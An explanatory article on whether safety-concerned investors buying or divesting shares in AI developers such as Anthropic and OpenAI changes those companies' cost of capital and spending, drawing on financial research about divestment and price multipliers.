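# What research on divestment implies for AI companies' cost of capital

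## How a share purchase could affect an AI company's funding

Divestment means selling, or refusing to hold, shares in a company because of the harm it does. Financial economists have long studied whether divestment makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, mostly for tobacco, weapons and fossil fuel companies. Some people who worry about advanced AI are now considering buying or keeping shares in the companies that build it, and want to know whether this makes it cheaper for those companies to raise money, and whether cheaper funding speeds up AI development.

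A socially conscious investor weighs a company's effects on others as well as returns. A safety-concerned investor is a socially conscious investor who worries about the danger from advanced AI. Suppose such an investor buys $1 million of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from one of its employees. This would be an ordinary purchase, since the shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day.

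The investor's $1 million goes to the employee, less brokers' fees. The employee pays tax on the gain and spends, saves or gives away the rest. Anthropic receives none of the money. It has the same number of shares outstanding as before, and it owes the investor what it previously owed the employee as a shareholder.

Buying shares on an exchange is a trade in the secondary market, where investors sell existing shares to one another and the company receives nothing. In the primary market, the company issues new shares or bonds and receives the money. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the sale that took it onto the exchange, included both new and existing shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company issued 1.103 billion of these, and existing holders sold the other 24 million. Of the $93.5 billion investors paid, about $91.6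 billion went to Anthropic before fees and about $2 billion went to the existing holders.

Two investors can buy the same stock on the same day in different markets, with only one of them funding the company. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the offering set aside up to 20% of its shares for individual (retail) investors. Anthropic received about 98 cents of each dollar that investors paid for shares allotted at $83. Trading then opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Someone who bought at that price paid a third more, but none of the money went to Anthropic.

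### Cost of capital

If a secondary purchase affects the company, it does so by changing the share price, which in turn changes the company's cost of capital. The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require for funding a company, and a new project must earn more than that to be worth doing.

Take a project that costs $100 million today and pays $110.5 million in a year's time, a return of 10.5%. If investors require 10%, the payment is worth $110.5 million ÷ 1.10, or about $100.45 million, today. That is more than the project costs, so the company should go ahead. If they require 11%, the same payment is worth only about $99.55 million and the company should leave the project alone. The gap between the two rates is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. (A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.)

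A higher share price lowers a company's cost of capital because, for given future payments, investors who buy at that price earn a lower return. A share that will pay $10 a year forever costs $100 when investors require a 10% return. Suppose that purchases unrelated to any news about the company push the price to $101. New buyers will earn $10 ÷ $101, or 9.9%, so the cost of capital has fallen by ten basis points. A 1% price rise has a smaller effect if most of the company's profits are expected in the distant future, as is usually assumed for AI developers, because the reduction in return is spread over more years.

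### How a higher share price could reach the company

A share purchase could affect a company's funding most directly through the company's next sale of new shares. Issuing shares dilutes existing owners, meaning it shrinks the fraction of the company they hold, but a higher share price lets the company raise the same money with fewer new shares. Anthropic's shares stood at about $122 on December 3, valuing the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). To raise $10 billion at that price, Anthropic would have to issue 82 million shares, compared with 120 million at the IPO price.

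OpenAI is an example in the other direction. It first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). It still raised $11 billion, but it had to issue about 12% more shares, which left its existing owners with a smaller stake than they would have had at the higher valuation.

A higher share price may also make borrowing cheaper. Lenders are repaid before shareholders if a company fails, so more valuable shares give them more protection, and the company can sell some shares to repay a debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, described debt that covers Anthropic's chip rental, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. A change of half a percentage point in the rate on $42 billion would change the interest by $210 million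 a year. But the parties settled those terms before Anthropic's shares traded on any exchange, and the lenders presumably gave more weight to Anthropic's revenue than to the price of its shares in private sales.

A company can also pay for acquisitions in its own shares, and if its share price is 1% higher, it needs about 1% fewer shares for the same deal.

A share purchase can also affect how a company pays its staff. AI developers pay staff partly in shares, so when the share price is higher they can offer the same package with fewer shares, and when there is a ready market staff can sell their shares without leaving. Companies sometimes use their own cash to buy these shares. In August 2026, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. In earlier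 sales, it had brought in outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares. An outsider who buys from an OpenAI employee may therefore save OpenAI an expense, which is the closest a purely secondary trade comes to giving the company money.

An additional buyer does not always make it easier for employees to sell their shares. According to the same report, Anthropic's staff sold less earlier in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion in shares that investors were ready to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the IPO. Another buyer would have made no difference then. Employees who have cashed out can also more easily afford to quit.

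Shareholders can also change what a company does by voting or talking with management, which doesn't depend on moving the share price. Economists call this "voice" and call divestment "exit." How much voice a share gives depends on its class and on who owns the other shares.

Nearly all the research on how trades affect a company's funding through its share price concerns selling. A fund that sells tobacco shares pushes their price down until other investors find the expected return high enough to buy them. A safety-concerned investor who buys AI shares pushes their price up until other holders are willing to sell. The same mechanism works in both directions, so an estimate for one can serve for the other. Refusing to buy counts as divestment. Selling the shares later reverses the purchase's effect on the price.

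### How AI companies raise money in late 2026

AI companies have very different needs for outside money. OpenAI is a private developer, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out an IPO this year. Anthropic was private until last month. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens the way to a public sale, with the US securities regulator on October 26. Both companies have raised money in private rounds, in which a company sells new shares to chosen investors. Their staff have sold shares through tender offers, in which a buyer offers many holders a fixed price at once. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) covered the latest private round, which Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) described as only a first instalment.

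| Date | Transaction | Who paid | Who received the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI tender offer, $6.6 billion | Outside investors | Staff | 金融界 |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI private round, $122 billion | Investors | OpenAI | 金融界 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic private round, $65 billion | Investors | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI tender offer, about $7 billion | OpenAI | Staff | 金融界 |
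| Nov 2026 | OpenAI private round, $11 billion | Investors | OpenAI | Deutscher |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic IPO, new shares, $91.6 billion | Investors | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic IPO, existing shares, about $2 billion | Investors | Selling holders | Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic private placement, $26 billion | Seven technology and chip companies | Anthropic | Anthropic |

In these deals, the two developers raised about $316 billion by selling new shares, while staff and other holders received about $16 billion for existing shares. The primary market has been very active, so the price of new shares matters to both companies.

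Selling new shares will probably remain a source of funding for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as showing $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave a figure of $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases. The IPO and the private placement added nearly $118 billion before fees, bringing Anthropic's cash to roughly $250 billion. It will have to cover the rest from revenue, or by selling more shares and taking on more debt. Dina reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. With revenue growing that fast, it is hard to say how much outside money Anthropic will still want.

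Large listed technology companies are in a different position because they pay for data centers mostly out of profits from other businesses, and some have been buying back their own shares. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $62 billion on buybacks, more than the roughly $52 billion it spent on capital projects. Capital spending has since grown a great deal. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Amazon forecast about $200 billion. Borrowing has also grown, and Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single offering in October 2025. When a company is buying back shares, a higher share price doesn't help it limit dilution and makes each repurchase more expensive. These companies' funding is more likely to be affected through the interest rate on their bonds, which share purchases influence only indirectly.

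These companies also invest in AI developers. The buyers in Anthropic's private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Dina put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at nearly 15% and Google's at about 14%. An investor who avoids Anthropic but holds Alphabet shares still owns part of Anthropic indirectly.

### Buying shares in a private company

Anyone can buy shares on an exchange, but shares in a private company usually come with restrictions on transfer. The company may have to approve the buyer, and it often has a right of first refusal, which lets it or its existing investors buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. If a safety-concerned investor bids for an employee's shares and the company itself uses that right, the investor gets no shares and the company pays the employee the agreed price, which leaves it with less cash.

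Anthropic controlled transfers of its shares fairly strictly before its IPO. A fund manager quoted in Garfinkle (2026), *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, said the company had tightened its process for admitting new shareholders. Christine Healey, who founded a broker of pre-IPO shares, told Garfinkle that demand for Anthropic shares was perhaps three to five times supply. Several others said $500,000 to $1 million would probably still be enough to buy into OpenAI. Buying $1 million of shares from an OpenAI employee is therefore possible, but that amount is near the minimum and the purchase needs the company's consent.

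Smaller buyers tend to go through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one investment and sells interests in itself. Sellers often describe these purchases as secondary, which can be misleading. If the vehicle bought its shares from an employee, no money reaches the developer. If it is collecting money to take part in a new funding round, the buyer's money goes through the vehicle to the developer, so the purchase is primary even if the seller calls it secondary. A purchase can also be a mix of the two. Someone who takes over another investor's place in a fund may also take over a promise to pay in more money later, and the fund may spend that money on new shares. To tell the difference, a buyer has to ask who is selling the underlying shares and whether the vehicle has already paid for them in full.

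### How much safety-concerned investors hold

Suppose that 10,000 people who worry about AI each hold $100,000 more of AI companies' shares than an index fund would give them, for a total of $1 billion. If they put all of it into Anthropic, they would own about 0.05% of the company at its early December value. Nobody publishes a count of such investors or their holdings, so this estimate is rough and could be several times too high or too low.

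A few early backers hold much more. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Each 1% of Anthropic is now worth about $22 billion, so even after years of dilution such stakes could total tens of billions of dollars. A fair guess for the whole group, excluding Anthropic's founders and staff, is $10 billion to $100 billion.

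Anthropic and OpenAI together are worth about $3.4 trillion, and the largest listed companies in the AI build-out are worth well over $10 trillion more. On these figures, safety-concerned investors own less than 1% of the total, and possibly less than 0.1%. Most of what they own probably comes from those early stakes, which were primary purchases, meaning the money went to the company. The 2021 backers paid Anthropic itself, in a $124 million round, when it had no product to sell.

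## How far investors' choices move the cost of capital

How much divestment raises a company's cost of capital depends on how far its share price has to fall before other investors buy the shares. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) first modeled this for a whole market in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, basing their answer on risk sharing. Investors dislike risk, so the more of a company's stock they already own, the higher the return they want for owning more.

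Suppose a company has 100 shares and each of 25 investors owns four. If one investor sells on moral grounds, the other 24 must hold about 4.17 shares each, 4% more than before. If five refuse the stock, the remaining 20 must hold five shares each, or 25% more. In standard models, the extra return that investors want for a company's own risk rises in proportion to how much of the stock they hold. Investors who wanted two percentage points a year for that risk when they held four shares will want 2.5 points when they hold five, and the price has to fall until the stock offers that return.

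In general, when investors with a fraction γ of all wealth refuse to hold a stock, everyone else's holdings of it have to grow by a fraction γ/(1 − γ), which is 1/24 or 5/20 in the example. This increase rises slowly when γ is small and very fast as γ approaches 1. If investors with 2% of wealth refuse, the others have to hold about 2% more, but if investors with 80% refuse, the others have to hold five times as much.

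A polluting company in Heinkel and colleagues' model can win back green investors by paying to clean up, and it does so when that costs less than the higher cost of capital it would otherwise face. With numbers Heinkel and colleagues considered realistic, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time put green investors' actual share at 10% at most.

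### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, showed that three inputs are enough to approximate the effect. (A journal published the paper in 2025.) The inputs are the share of wealth that belongs to socially conscious investors (γ), the share of the stock market that the targeted companies make up (d), and the correlation between returns on the targeted stocks and on all the others (ρ), which is 1 if the two groups always move together. The formula is

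rise in cost of capital ≈ market premium × d × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

where the market premium is the extra yearly return that investors want for holding stocks instead of a safe asset, about 6%.

Berk and van Binsbergen treated the companies that the index provider FTSE excludes from its socially screened US index as the targeted companies. These made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the other companies. Socially conscious funds held 2% of mutual fund assets.

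These numbers show where the formula comes from. When the socially conscious investors sell, the investors who hold the other 98% of wealth have to hold all the targeted stocks, which rise from 27% to 27.55% of their stock portfolios, an increase of 0.55% of the portfolio. In exchange, they sell other stocks to the socially conscious investors. Someone who takes on more oil shares and gives up some bank shares ends up with almost the same risk as before, because the two mostly rise and fall together. Trading in the other stocks can cancel a fraction ρ² of the added risk, or 86.5%, and the remaining 13.5% amounts to 0.074% of the portfolio. Investors want 6% a year for bearing the risk of a whole market portfolio, so they want 0.074% × 6%, or 0.45 basis points, for bearing this remaining risk, close to the 0.44 that Berk and van Binsbergen reported.

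When ρ is close to 1, the term 1 − ρ² nearly equals 2 × (1 − ρ), which is easier to work out by hand. With d rounded to a quarter, this approximation gives 0.43 basis points.

An increase of this size would take only about $4,000 off the value of the $100 million project discussed earlier, so it would rarely change a decision. Raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point would require γ/(1 − γ) to be about 4.6, which means socially conscious investors would need to hold 82% of all wealth. This agrees with Berk and van Binsbergen, who put the share needed for a significant effect at over 80%.

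The effect stays small under other plausible inputs. Some industry groups put socially conscious investors' share as high as 33%, which raises the result to 10.6 basis points. A narrower set of targeted companies, with 18% of the market and a correlation of only 0.8, gives 0.79 basis points when γ is 2%. The effect is small mainly because the correlation is high. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that the high correlation makes some investors willing to hold more of the targeted stocks "for almost no inducement."

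### The test on the 4Good index

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in market data, using the FTSE USA 4Good, a screened index tracked by the world's largest social index fund, which Vanguard runs. If demand from such funds matters, a stock's price should rise when it enters the index and fall when it leaves. Between 2002 and 2021, entry raised the price by 0.24% on average, which is too little to distinguish from zero. If the price falls by 0.25% when the required return rises by one basis point (a sensitivity of 25), that increase is equivalent to lowering the cost of capital by about one basis point. The average returns of stocks inside and outside the index also barely differed.

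This test is informative only if funds bought the stocks added to the index. The Vanguard fund held $12 billion in 2021, in a market worth about $50 trillion, so its purchases came to a few hundredths of a percent of each company. *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (Van der Beck, 2022) repeated the test with data on fund holdings. (ESG, for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for funds with social criteria.) Mutual funds as a group traded in the expected direction in only 192 of 342 changes to the index. Where index funds followed the change, mutual funds bought about 3.2% of the company's shares and the stock returned about 5.3% more, or roughly 1.7% for each 1% bought. Selecting the changes with unusually heavy index-fund trading gave an estimate of 0.87% for each 1% bought.

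These results make the original finding of no effect much less convincing, but they could be biased. Index funds often trade only the largest and most liquid stocks in an index, and van der Beck acknowledged that these stocks may have been doing well anyway. Choosing the cases after seeing who traded makes this hard to rule out.

### Investors who do not respond to prices

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula treats everyone without social concerns as a possible buyer. But a passive investor is a fund that holds the whole market in fixed proportions, so it does not buy more of a stock when the price falls. If 20 of the 25 investors in the earlier example are passive and one of the other five sells her four shares, only four investors will buy them, and each goes from four shares to five. The extra return they want for the company's risk rises by 25%, compared with 4% when all 24 remaining investors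 were willing to trade.

Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, include passive investors in a model of 500 stocks in which green investors drop the five most polluting companies each year for ten years. The effect depends almost entirely on the ratio of green investors to active investors, who respond to prices, unlike passive ones. If green investors are 5% of the market and half of the rest are active, the first companies dropped see their cost of capital rise by 1–2 basis points and their share prices fall by 0.2–0.5%. If green investors are 15% and only a tenth of the rest are active, those companies' cost of capital rises by 18–24 basis points and their share prices fall by 2.8–6.3%.

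Some evidence supports the assumption that so few investors are active. Passive funds held 53% of US equity fund assets in 2021, and many managers described as active stay close to an index or rarely trade. The 15% figure is harder to defend for current divestment. Cheng and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that sustainable funds held 6.8% of global fund assets at the end of 2024, and those funds don't all avoid the same companies. The estimate of 18–24 basis points is therefore probably too high for current divestment, although the estimated effect of each share sold could still be right.

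The effect is larger if the targeted stocks share a risk that other stocks don't have. New climate policy, for example, could hurt all heavy polluters at once. An investor who buys these stocks from green investors can't diversify that risk away by holding several of them, and so wants a higher return (in the earlier formula, ρ is lower). When Cheng and colleagues added a small shared risk to their high case, the cost of capital rose by 22–30 basis points instead of 18–24. With a risk four times as large, it rose by 93–136 basis points, and prices fell by 10.8–13.6%. They knew of no measurement of the shared risk's actual size, so the highest figures depend on an untested assumption. AI companies' shares also tend to move together on news about AI, so this extension of the model is the most relevant to them.

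The effect of exclusion also depends on the company's size. When one excluded company was made four times as large in the model, its share price fell by 7.4–12.6%, because the few active investors had to take a large position in it.

Prices also respond to what investors expect others to do later. For a company due for exclusion in ten years, about 70% of the price fall came immediately. By the same logic, a purchase should raise the price less if everyone expects the buyer to sell next year than if it looks permanent.

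### Evidence from returns and fund flows

Some studies of actual returns find far larger effects than any of these models. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), whose work Cheng and colleagues discuss, estimated that "sin stocks" (alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies) returned 250 basis points a year more than comparable stocks. If that gap were entirely due to investors refusing to hold these stocks, the effect on prices would be very large. For a company whose dividends are 4% of its share price and grow steadily, adding 2.5 percentage points to the required return would raise the dividend yield to 6.5% and lower the share price by 38%.

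Investors' refusal to hold these stocks probably doesn't explain most of the gap in returns. Tobacco companies face lawsuits and new taxes, and investors could want a higher return for those risks even if nobody objected to smoking. Luck also plays a part, because average returns are very noisy. If a group of stocks typically beats or trails the market by ten percentage points in a given year, the standard error of its average advantage is still about 1.6 points after 40 years.

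Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) found that expected returns differ by 180 basis points or more between companies one standard deviation apart in carbon emissions. Cheng and colleagues' model suggests that most of such a gap could come from risk. The version of the model that comes closest to this finding has a spread of 107–155 basis points, of which green investors cause only 11–14. The rest is compensation for climate risk and would remain even if nobody divested.

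High past returns can even accompany a fall in the cost of capital. When money flows into a group of stocks, their prices rise and their owners do well, but anyone who buys afterwards should expect a lower return. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2022) found that green stocks beat polluting ones by 174% in total from 2012 to 2020. Investors' enthusiasm had probably made funding cheaper for green companies, yet using those returns to measure the cost of capital would suggest that they had to pay more for it. Sales under political pressure have sometimes had very little effect on prices. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found only weak effects from the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa.

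In *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (2023), van der Beck avoided some of these problems by studying trades instead of average returns. He estimated how readily institutions swap one stock for another, using price changes unrelated to companies' prospects, such as those that occur when funds reinvest their dividends. From this, he estimated that each dollar flowing into ESG stocks raises their total market value by $0.70. The figure was $0.40 in the 2022 draft and $0.50 in the version he presented in December 2024, so it is sensitive to choices in the method. The main possible confounder is news, because investors tend to buy when they hear something good about a company. Unless the method excludes every such purchase, it will attribute to the trade a price rise that the news caused.

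### Price multipliers

These results are easier to compare as price multipliers. A price multiplier is the percentage by which a share price rises when investors buy 1% of the company's shares for reasons unrelated to its prospects. It also equals the number of dollars that each dollar of purchases adds to the company's market value. For example, buying 1% of a $100 billion company costs $1 billion, and if the price then rises by 0.7%, the company is worth $700 million more, so the multiplier is 0.7.

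Converting Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate into a multiplier requires the share price's sensitivity to the cost of capital. A share whose dividends are 4% of its price and grow steadily has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. Their estimated rise of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital therefore lowers the price by 25 × 0.0044%, or 0.11%. Investors with 2% of wealth would normally own 2% of each company, so 2% of the shares change hands when they divest, and the multiplier is 0.11 ÷ 2, or about 0.05. A sensitivity of 50, which might suit a company with most of its profits far in the future, would double the multiplier.

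Cheng and colleagues reported price changes directly. In their high case, green investors sell 15% of each excluded company and the price falls by 2.8–6.3%, so the multiplier is 0.2–0.4. Their low case assumes that half of the other investors are active and gives a multiplier of 0.04–0.10, which is close to Berk and van Binsbergen's result, as expected under that assumption. Van der Beck's $0.70 is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.7.

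| Estimate | Shares changing hands | Price change | Price multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 2% | 0.11% | about 0.05 |
| Cheng and colleagues, low case | 5% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Cheng and colleagues, high case | 15% | 2.8–6.3% | 0.2–0.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, high case with a large shared risk | 15% | 10.8–13.6% | 0.7–0.9 |
| van der Beck | $1 of purchases | $0.70 of market value | 0.7 |

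The $0.70 estimate probably understates the effect of buying a single company's stock. ESG funds own many of the same stocks as everyone else, so moving a dollar into them from an ordinary index fund buys much less than a dollar of additional green stocks. Van der Beck's 2022 draft estimated $0.40 for fund flows, but a multiplier of 1.11 for a single green stock. Chaudhry (2026), in a conference discussion of the paper *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, put the typical estimate for a single stock higher, at about 2.

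In the paper that Chaudhry was discussing, van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue that such estimates are unreliable. They show that the usual methods give badly wrong results when the price changes they rely on are long-lasting or predictable. An investor who expects a cheap stock to stay cheap has less reason to buy it than one who expects it to recover next month, so investors' weak response to one kind of price change is a poor guide to their response to another. The objection is serious, although van Binsbergen also co-wrote the paper behind the 0.44 estimate and has a position to defend.

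The true multipliers may not be small, however. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* describes a different bias in the opposite direction. In its calibrated model, standard methods recover a demand curve only about 40% as steep as the real one. A steeper curve means the price has to move more before investors will change their holdings. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) went further and argued that no data can settle the matter without assumptions about how investors think.

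The effect of buying shares also depends on where the money comes from. The multipliers above mostly apply to people who switch from one stock to another. Someone who buys shares with money from a savings account also raises demand for stocks in general. Estimates of that effect are higher because, as *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026) explains, stocks are closer substitutes for one another than for bonds. Gabaix and Koijen (2021) estimate that each dollar moved into stocks adds around $5 to the market's total value. That estimate is also disputed, and the gain is spread over the whole market, so any one company gets only a small part of it.

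A multiplier of 0.05 is hard to believe for a single stock, since it requires nearly all other investors to be alert and willing to trade. A value between 0.2 and 1 seems more likely, and 2 is possible. At a price sensitivity of 25, buying and holding 1% of a company's shares would lower its cost of capital by 0.8 to 4 basis points, or by 8 if the multiplier is 2.

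## Whether a higher share price makes AI companies spend more

A company that sells new shares collects more money for them if its share price has risen. For each dollar that investors spend on existing shares, the extra money is roughly

extra money raised ≈ price multiplier × (value of new shares issued in the year ÷ market value)

Suppose the 10,000 investors imagined earlier put their $1 billion into Anthropic. With a multiplier of 0.3, their purchases add $300 million to a market value of $2.2 trillion, or about 0.014%. If Anthropic then sells $100 billion of new shares over the next year, it receives 0.014% more for them, or about $14 million. That is 1.4 cents for each dollar the investors spent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $14 million of revenue every four hours.

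The table repeats the calculation for other multipliers and companies. The results are illustrative, because nobody knows how many shares these companies will sell next year. The OpenAI row is based on the company raising as much as it did in its two 2026 rounds, and the last row is for an invented company that buys back $60 billion of its own shares.

| Company | Market value | New shares in a year | Multiplier 0.05 | Multiplier 0.3 | Multiplier 0.7 | Multiplier 2 |
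|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | $100 billion | 0.2 cents | 1.4 cents | 3.2 cents | 9 cents |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $133 billion | 0.5 cents | 3.2 cents | 7.4 cents | 21 cents |
| Listed company with buybacks | $4 trillion | –$60 billion | –0.1 cents | –0.5 cents | –1.1 cents | –3 cents |

For Anthropic, the more likely multipliers of 0.2 to 1 give about 0.9 to 4.5 cents. The true figure could be near the top of that range because AI companies' shares tend to move together, which leaves investors with few close substitutes. The effect also adds up over time, so 1.4 cents becomes about 7 over five years if the investors keep their shares, the price effect lasts, and Anthropic sells the same fraction of new shares each year.

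But Anthropic might not spend any of the extra money. It could sell slightly fewer shares and still raise $100 billion, and the $14 million would then benefit existing shareholders by diluting their stakes less. A company would do this if it first decided how much computing power to rent and then raised what it needed, but it would spend the extra if it raised as much as investors would give it.

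### Companies that depend on selling shares

Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, tested whether share prices have a larger effect on spending at companies that need to sell shares to fund their next project. They sorted US listed companies from 1980 to 1999 into five groups by how dependent they were on new equity, judging this from cash flow, dividends, cash holdings and debt. Each extra dollar of market value was associated with 3.3 cents of extra capital spending over the following year in the most dependent group, compared with 1.2 cents in the least dependent.

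With a multiplier of 0.3, a dollar of share purchases would raise spending by about 1 cent at a dependent company and 0.4 cents at other companies. The estimate for a dependent company is close to the 1.4 cents for Anthropic, although it comes from entirely different data.

Both estimates are probably too high for a share purchase that carries no news about the company, because share prices also rise when a company's prospects improve, and better prospects are themselves a reason to invest. Baker and colleagues tried to separate mispricing from prospects by looking at returns over the next three years, on the theory that overpriced shares do badly later. Spending did follow this measure more closely at equity-dependent companies than at others, but later returns are a very noisy measure of whether a share was overpriced.

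In their model, purchases and divestment also affect spending less symmetrically than they affect share prices. When a dependent company's shares are underpriced, it gives up good projects because selling shares to pay for them would cost its owners too much. When its shares are overpriced, it sells as many as it can but invests no more than before, and keeps the rest of the money as cash or uses it to reduce debt. A purchase would therefore raise spending only if the shares were underpriced to begin with. Baker and colleagues noted that the result changes if shareholders won't let a company hold on to the money, since it may then spend it on acquisitions.

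OpenAI looks dependent on outside money, and so does Anthropic, whose compute commitments far exceed its cash. A company that is buying back shares doesn't look dependent on outside money. The loss in the last row of the table applies if such a company buys a fixed number of shares. If it has instead set aside a fixed number of dollars, a higher share price doesn't affect its cash, and it retires fewer shares.

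### The exemption for cash-rich companies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He advised people worried about AI not to invest in any AI company that could plausibly be short of funding. He exempted Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because they had "essentially unlimited cash," but he did not exempt Facebook's parent, Meta.

In an online discussion the same year, one commenter estimated the effect for Microsoft. Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, so the commenter considered only its borrowing, and assumed that its interest rate would rise from 2% to 4% if its $300 share price fell by two-thirds. On $60 billion of debt, each one-cent fall in the share price would then cost Microsoft $60,000 a year. The commenter guessed that selling $300,000 of shares would lower the price by one cent for one month,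 costing Microsoft $5,000, and that Microsoft would have spent a tenth of this on AI. The sale would therefore cut AI spending by $500.

That is probably too high. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall in the share price would lower its market value by $74 million, nearly 250 times the amount sold. With a lasting multiplier of 0.3, the sale would lower the market value by $90,000 and add only about $70 a year to Microsoft's interest bill. But a tenth may be too low for AI's share, because a company that is expanding its data centers could spend most of an extra dollar on them even if AI is a small part of its total budget.

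The commenter also argued that a purchase can't enrich a company by more than the buyer spends. If $1,000 of purchases made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, Microsoft could profit by buying the shares itself, and would continue until the opportunity disappeared. This is a sensible limit on the company's gain, but not on the rise in its market value, which exceeds the amount spent whenever the multiplier is above 1. The company receives the full amount spent only if it is the one selling the shares.

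The large technology companies have borrowed far more since then. In 2026, ashl argued in *ashl's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that this borrowing undermines the exemption. If even Google has to issue bonds to pay for data centers, ashl reasoned, its cash is limited, and a higher share price could help it borrow and build more.

The premise is right, but the effect is still small. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and has $200 billion of debt, and that, as before, losing two-thirds of its value would add two percentage points to its interest rate. Buying $1 billion of its shares at a multiplier of 0.3 would save the company about $600,000 a year, or 0.06 cents per dollar of shares bought, even if all its debt were repriced at once. A company that borrows heavily is also not necessarily short of money. In Baker and colleagues' model, a company that can still borrow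 on fair terms doesn't need to sell shares, so a low share price doesn't hold back its investment.

### How slowly companies respond to the market

Large companies may not react to a small change in the cost of capital. Managers usually approve a project if its expected return exceeds a hurdle rate, which they choose themselves. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collected these rates, along with managers' own estimates of their cost of capital, from companies' conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. The data cover about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries.

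When a company's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its hurdle rate didn't move on average for the first two years. After three to four years, it had moved by 0.25 percentage points for each point of change, and the response was close to one for one only after more than ten years. Managers often defended stable rates as a way to keep investment disciplined. Gormsen and Huber calculated that this slow adjustment makes investment about a tenth as sensitive to the cost of capital as in a standard model.

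Suppose investors spend $40 billion on 1% of a $4 trillion technology company, and its cost of capital falls by four basis points, the figure for a multiplier of 1. Its hurdle rate would be about one basis point lower after three to four years, by which time AI development could look very different. Gormsen and Huber found that companies' annual investment falls by about 0.8% of their capital when the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital widens by one percentage point. If the company has $500 billion of capital, cutting the hurdle rate by one basis point would raise its investment by about $40 million a year, or 0.1 cents for each dollar of shares bought.

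This slow response matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, because a young company with more plans than it can fund is limited by how much money it can raise, whatever its hurdle rate.

Some evidence suggests that managers respond to very large shifts in investor demand. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber reported that green companies' perceived cost of capital fell well below that of polluting companies after 2016, as money poured into sustainable funds. Some of the largest energy companies also began using lower hurdle rates for renewable energy than for their other divisions. But governments were becoming more concerned about climate change in the same years, which could have made green projects look safer regardless of the funds. The funds also came to manage nearly $3 trillion, perhaps 30 to 300 times what safety-concerned investors hold in AI companies.

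### Private sales with more buyers than shares

The calculations so far assume that an extra buyer pushes the price up. In a private sale at a fixed price, an extra buyer may simply replace another. Suppose employees offer $1 billion of shares, investors bid for $4 billion, and the company fills the same fraction of each bid. A new bid for $1 million gets about $250,000 of shares that would otherwise have gone to other bidders. The employees receive the same amount and the company's position doesn't change, but the other bidders still have $250,000 to invest and may put it into other AI companies. Buying Anthropic's shares before its IPO, when demand far exceeded supply, probably worked much like this.

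An extra bid in a private sale could matter later if the sale price influences the next funding round. Investors look at recent trades, and a company whose sale is heavily oversubscribed learns that it can ask for more. OpenAI's experience suggests that this influence is weak, at least when prospects are changing quickly. In August it bought shares from staff at an unchanged valuation of $852 billion, and about three months later investors bought shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% more.

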